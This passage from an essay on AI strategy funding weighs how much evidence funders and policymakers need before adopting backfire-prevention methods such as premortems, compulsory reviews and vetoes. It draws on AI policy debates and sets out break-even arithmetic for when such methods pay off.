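Laboratories also have a legal reason to be wary of keeping such records. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can be used against them in court. A laboratory that recorded a 10 per cent chance that its model would help criminals, and released it anyway, would be giving future opponents useful evidence. Funders face less of this risk, which is one reason to start with them.

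### How much evidence to demand

All three tests would take months or years, but a funder has to decide now whether to hold a premortem next week. On the strictest view, nobody should adopt a method until trials show that it improves outcomes. CAST showed that a sensible treatment can improve a good proxy and still harm patients badly. Methods for preventing backfire can do harm too, and once an organisation adopts one, its staff have an interest in keeping it.

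There has been a similar argument in AI policy. In 2024, seventeen researchers called for policy based on science and evidence, and wrote that "highly committal" measures should require strong evidence of the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a related reason that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that US administrations with very different views of regulation have also told federal agencies to rely on evidence.

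Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have never happened. They note that nine successful space shuttle launches helped lull engineers into neglecting warnings before the Challenger disaster. Companies also control much of the information about AI and have reasons to withhold it. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof. They also say that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose.

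The history justifies suspicion, but it does not show that a particular demand for evidence is wrong. Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful here. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, while process rules govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering models or reporting incidents, because these produce the missing evidence with little burden.

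The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. By July 2025, several of the researchers whom Casper and colleagues had criticised were also asking governments to make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices.

The same distinction applies to backfire-prevention methods. A premortem that leaves the decision with the team resembles a process rule, while a committee that can block a grant resembles a substantive one. If eight people spend three hours on a premortem at $100 an hour each, it costs $2,400, or about 0.01 per cent of a $20 million grant. A trial large enough to prove that premortems prevent backfires would cost far more, so it makes little sense to demand one before trying a premortem, provided there is a plausible reason to expect it to help.

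But staff time is the only downside included in this argument. Casper and colleagues call the downside of some process rules "practically negligible", since at worst a company might do some unnecessary paperwork. A premortem can have a much larger downside, because it may lead a funder to drop a good plan.

### The break-even rule

A funder should use a method if the harm it prevents is greater than the good it destroys plus its own cost. Let b be the share of plans that would backfire without the method, L the loss from each backfire and G the gain from each good plan. The method prevents a share d of the backfires, wrongly stops a share f of the good plans, and costs c per plan. It is worth using if:

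b × d × L > (1 − b) × f × G + c

Suppose 20 of every 100 plans would backfire and lose 100 each, and the other 80 are good and would gain 50 each. A method that prevents one backfire in ten saves 2 × 100 = 200. If it also stops one good plan in twenty, it loses 4 × 50 = 200, so it breaks even before counting the resources it uses. If those resources are worth 1 per plan, a fiftieth of what a good plan gains, the method can stop at most one good plan in forty and still break even.

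The backfire rate makes a large difference. With the same loss and gain, and ignoring the method's cost, these are the largest shares of good plans that a method can wrongly stop and still break even:

| Backfire rate without the method | If it prevents one backfire in ten | If it prevents half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 49% | 19% | 96% |

Someone who shares Karnofsky's view that a typical project has near-even odds of backfiring should therefore tolerate many false alarms, while someone who thinks that one project in twenty backfires should tolerate very few. So they could disagree about whether to hold a premortem even if they agreed about all of its effects.

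The rule also depends on what the funder does with the money from a dropped plan. The figures above assume that this money produces no value. If the funder spends it on another plan of average quality, which is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, stopping a good plan loses only 30, and stopping a bad one gains 120. The method that prevents one backfire in ten could then stop one good plan in ten and still break even. A funder with a queue of good applicants can therefore be more cautious than a campaign that has one chance to pass a bill.

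Nobody knows d or f for premortems in AI strategy, but a funder can estimate the most damage premortems could do by counting the plans they lead it to drop. If they make it drop one plan in 100, then at worst both plans dropped out of every 200 were good. The funder would lose 100, and preventing one of the 40 backfires among those 200 plans would make up for that. An organisation whose premortems stop a third of its plans can't rule out a large loss this way.

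### Harms from the methods themselves

Counting dropped plans misses the harm a method does to plans that go ahead. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) performed a quick premortem on the idea of holding premortems in government. They like the technique, though they kept no written record of their own premortems. Miller led a team that reviewed a couple of dozen US military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, and he recalls that the team always learned something new from a premortem. But he and Rosenblum foresaw three ways a premortem could go wrong.

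The first is that opponents inside the organisation will use the results. They imagine an opponent telling the defence secretary that the strategy is obviously flawed because "we found a dozen major problems in no more than an hour". A dozen is not many, since teams at the Savannah River nuclear site listed 32 risks in an average session. A long list shows that the exercise worked, not that the plan is unusually bad, but a director who has seen only one such list may not know this. The foundation could protect itself by keeping lists from earlier grants that went well, for comparison.

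Their second worry is that the list could leak. In AI strategy, a company might use it to discredit the testing organisation, or a lobbyist might use it to argue against a bill. Giving a sealed copy to someone outside the team reduces the risk, although a court could still order its release.

The third is that participants will dilute the plan, or delay it in a futile effort to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum warn that a plan with very little risk may also have little or no benefit. In the example above, a review that removed 5 per cent of the value of every good plan, and left the bad ones as harmful as before, would lose 80 × 2.5 = 200, as much as stopping one good plan in twenty. That loss would cancel the benefit of preventing one backfire in ten, yet the funder's records would show no dropped grants. Delay can also reduce a plan's value without anyone dropping the plan, as when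 a bill misses its vote.

Outside reviewers can make dilution worse if they are promoting a policy of their own. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the options to those they favour, from honest brokers, who widen the range of options. A premortem needs mostly honest brokers, while a devil's advocate is openly an issue advocate.

A method can also make people less careful. Staff who have held a premortem may feel they have dealt with the risks and approve a plan they would otherwise have questioned. If reviews led the funder in the example to approve two more harmful plans for every 100 it considered, the reviews would again lose as much as they saved.

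### An afternoon's exercise, a compulsory review and a veto

A method should need more evidence the more damage it could do if it turned out to be useless or worse. A voluntary exercise that takes an afternoon and leaves the decision with the team needs only a plausible mechanism and some evidence from other fields that it finds real problems. The team should record what changed and why, which takes a few minutes. It should drop the exercise if 20 sessions have changed nothing important, or if people keep abandoning plans over risks that nobody can describe precisely.

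A compulsory review needs more evidence, because it delays every plan, including those that were already fine. Results from volunteers may also not carry over, since volunteers may look hard for flaws while staff who must complete a form before a deadline may do the minimum. The funder should therefore want a randomised comparison, in games or on its own grants, in which the review is compulsory. The comparison should show that assessors who do not know which plans were reviewed rate the reviewed ones better, by enough to outweigh the delay and the cost. Some of this evidence can come only from using the review, so it would be reasonable to introduce the requirement for two years and let it lapse unless the results support it.

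A veto needs the strongest evidence, because it lets a reviewer stop a plan that the decision-maker still believes in. Stopping a plan is worthwhile only if its chance of backfiring is greater than G ÷ (L + G), where G is the gain if the plan works and L is the loss if it backfires. With a loss of 100 and a gain of 50, that threshold is one in three. A funder should then want evidence that more than a third of the plans a reviewer would veto do backfire, not just that they backfire more often than other plans.

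A shadow experiment could provide this evidence. For a few years, reviewers would record which mid-sized grants they would veto, seal their verdicts and let the grants go ahead. If 60 per cent of the grants they would have vetoed backfire, a sample of 20 would give the funder about a three in four chance of showing that the rate is above a third. Comparing backfire rates with and without a method would take far more grants. About 12 of the 20 grants would do harm. The funder would have made them anyway under its old rules, but reviewers would need permission to unseal a verdict if they foresaw grave and irreversible harm.

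If a harm of that kind meant a loss of 5,000 instead of 100, a veto would be worthwhile whenever the chance of backfire was above about 1 per cent, and no feasible trial could show whether a reviewer's warnings meet that standard. The case for a veto would have to rest on argument, for example about a particular way that publishing a finding could help someone build a weapon. But in AI strategy, stopping a plan can also be catastrophic. If the blocked project would have prevented a disaster of the same size, G is 5,000 as well, and the threshold rises to one half. A veto that rests on argument alone should therefore cover only a few kinds of harm, named in advance, and the reviewer should have to explain in writing what the world would lose without the plan.
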